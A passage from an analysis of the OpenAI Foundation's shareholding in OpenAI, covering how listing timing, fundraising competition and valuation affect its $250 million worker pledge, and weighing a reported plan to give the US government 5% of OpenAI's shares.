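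It is a better excuse for slow progress on the $25 billion. With a listing in the first half of 2027 and the same six-month wait, the Foundation could begin selling on the market between July and December of that year. Until then it has to find private buyers, and OpenAI is looking for them as well:

| Sum the Foundation might raise | As a share of OpenAI's $20 billion round |
|---|---|
| $250 million | 1.25% |
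| $1 billion | 5% |
| $25 billion | 125% |

When a company can't easily sell all the new shares it wants to, its board has reason to discourage a large shareholder from selling to the same investors. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board. A $250 million sale would hardly matter to the Foundation or OpenAI, but a sale of several billion dollars could compete directly with OpenAI's fundraising.

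Waiting could also make the Foundation richer. If it still owns about 22% of OpenAI, its stake would be worth roughly $275 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, up from $190 billion in March. To raise $250 million, it would need to sell about one in 1,100 of its shares, compared with one in 760 at the March price. The new investors' $20 billion would dilute its stake only slightly, because that is about 1.6% of the company at the higher valuation.

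But OpenAI is still trying to get the $1.25 trillion valuation. At that valuation, the Foundation's stake would be worth $33 billion less on paper than at the $1.4 trillion OpenAI reportedly wanted in September, a difference of more than 130 times the pledge. Lenders would probably lend less against shares whose price is this uncertain.

The delay also means that people who want to check the Foundation's claims will probably have to wait until 2027 for a public prospectus. The prospectus would give the size of the Foundation's stake, which could settle whether it is closer to 21% or 23%, and describe any important dealings between the Foundation and the company. It might also show how the Foundation has been paying for its grants.

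### Five per cent for the government

OpenAI's reported offer in July to give the US government 5% of its shares would share the gains from AI in a very different way. Most of the cost would fall on people who contribute nothing to the pledge. Suppose OpenAI issued new shares to the government, so that every existing owner's fraction shrank by 5%. At the $852 billion valuation, a Foundation with 22% would lose:

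0.05 × 0.22 × $852 billion ≈ $9.4 billion

The other shareholders would lose about $33 billion. The Foundation alone would lose about 37 times what it pledged to workers, and the money would go to an owner with no obligation to spend any of it on those workers.

If the government set the stake aside for workers and spent 5% of its value each year, it would spend about $2.1 billion a year for as long as the shares kept their value. That is more than eight times the $250 million pledge, and roughly 70% of what states now receive under the main federal law on training and job-search help. Divided among all Americans, it would be about $6 each a year.

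The offer's main advantage over the pledge is that voters can remove a government that spends the money badly, while they can't remove the Foundation's directors. But a government that owns part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to regulate it lightly, a conflict much like the one the Foundation already has.

Owning the shares wouldn't give the government immediate cash either, because OpenAI is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. The Treasury would have to sell some of its stake to fund any training. Until OpenAI lists, the Treasury would be looking for the same private buyers as the Foundation and the company.
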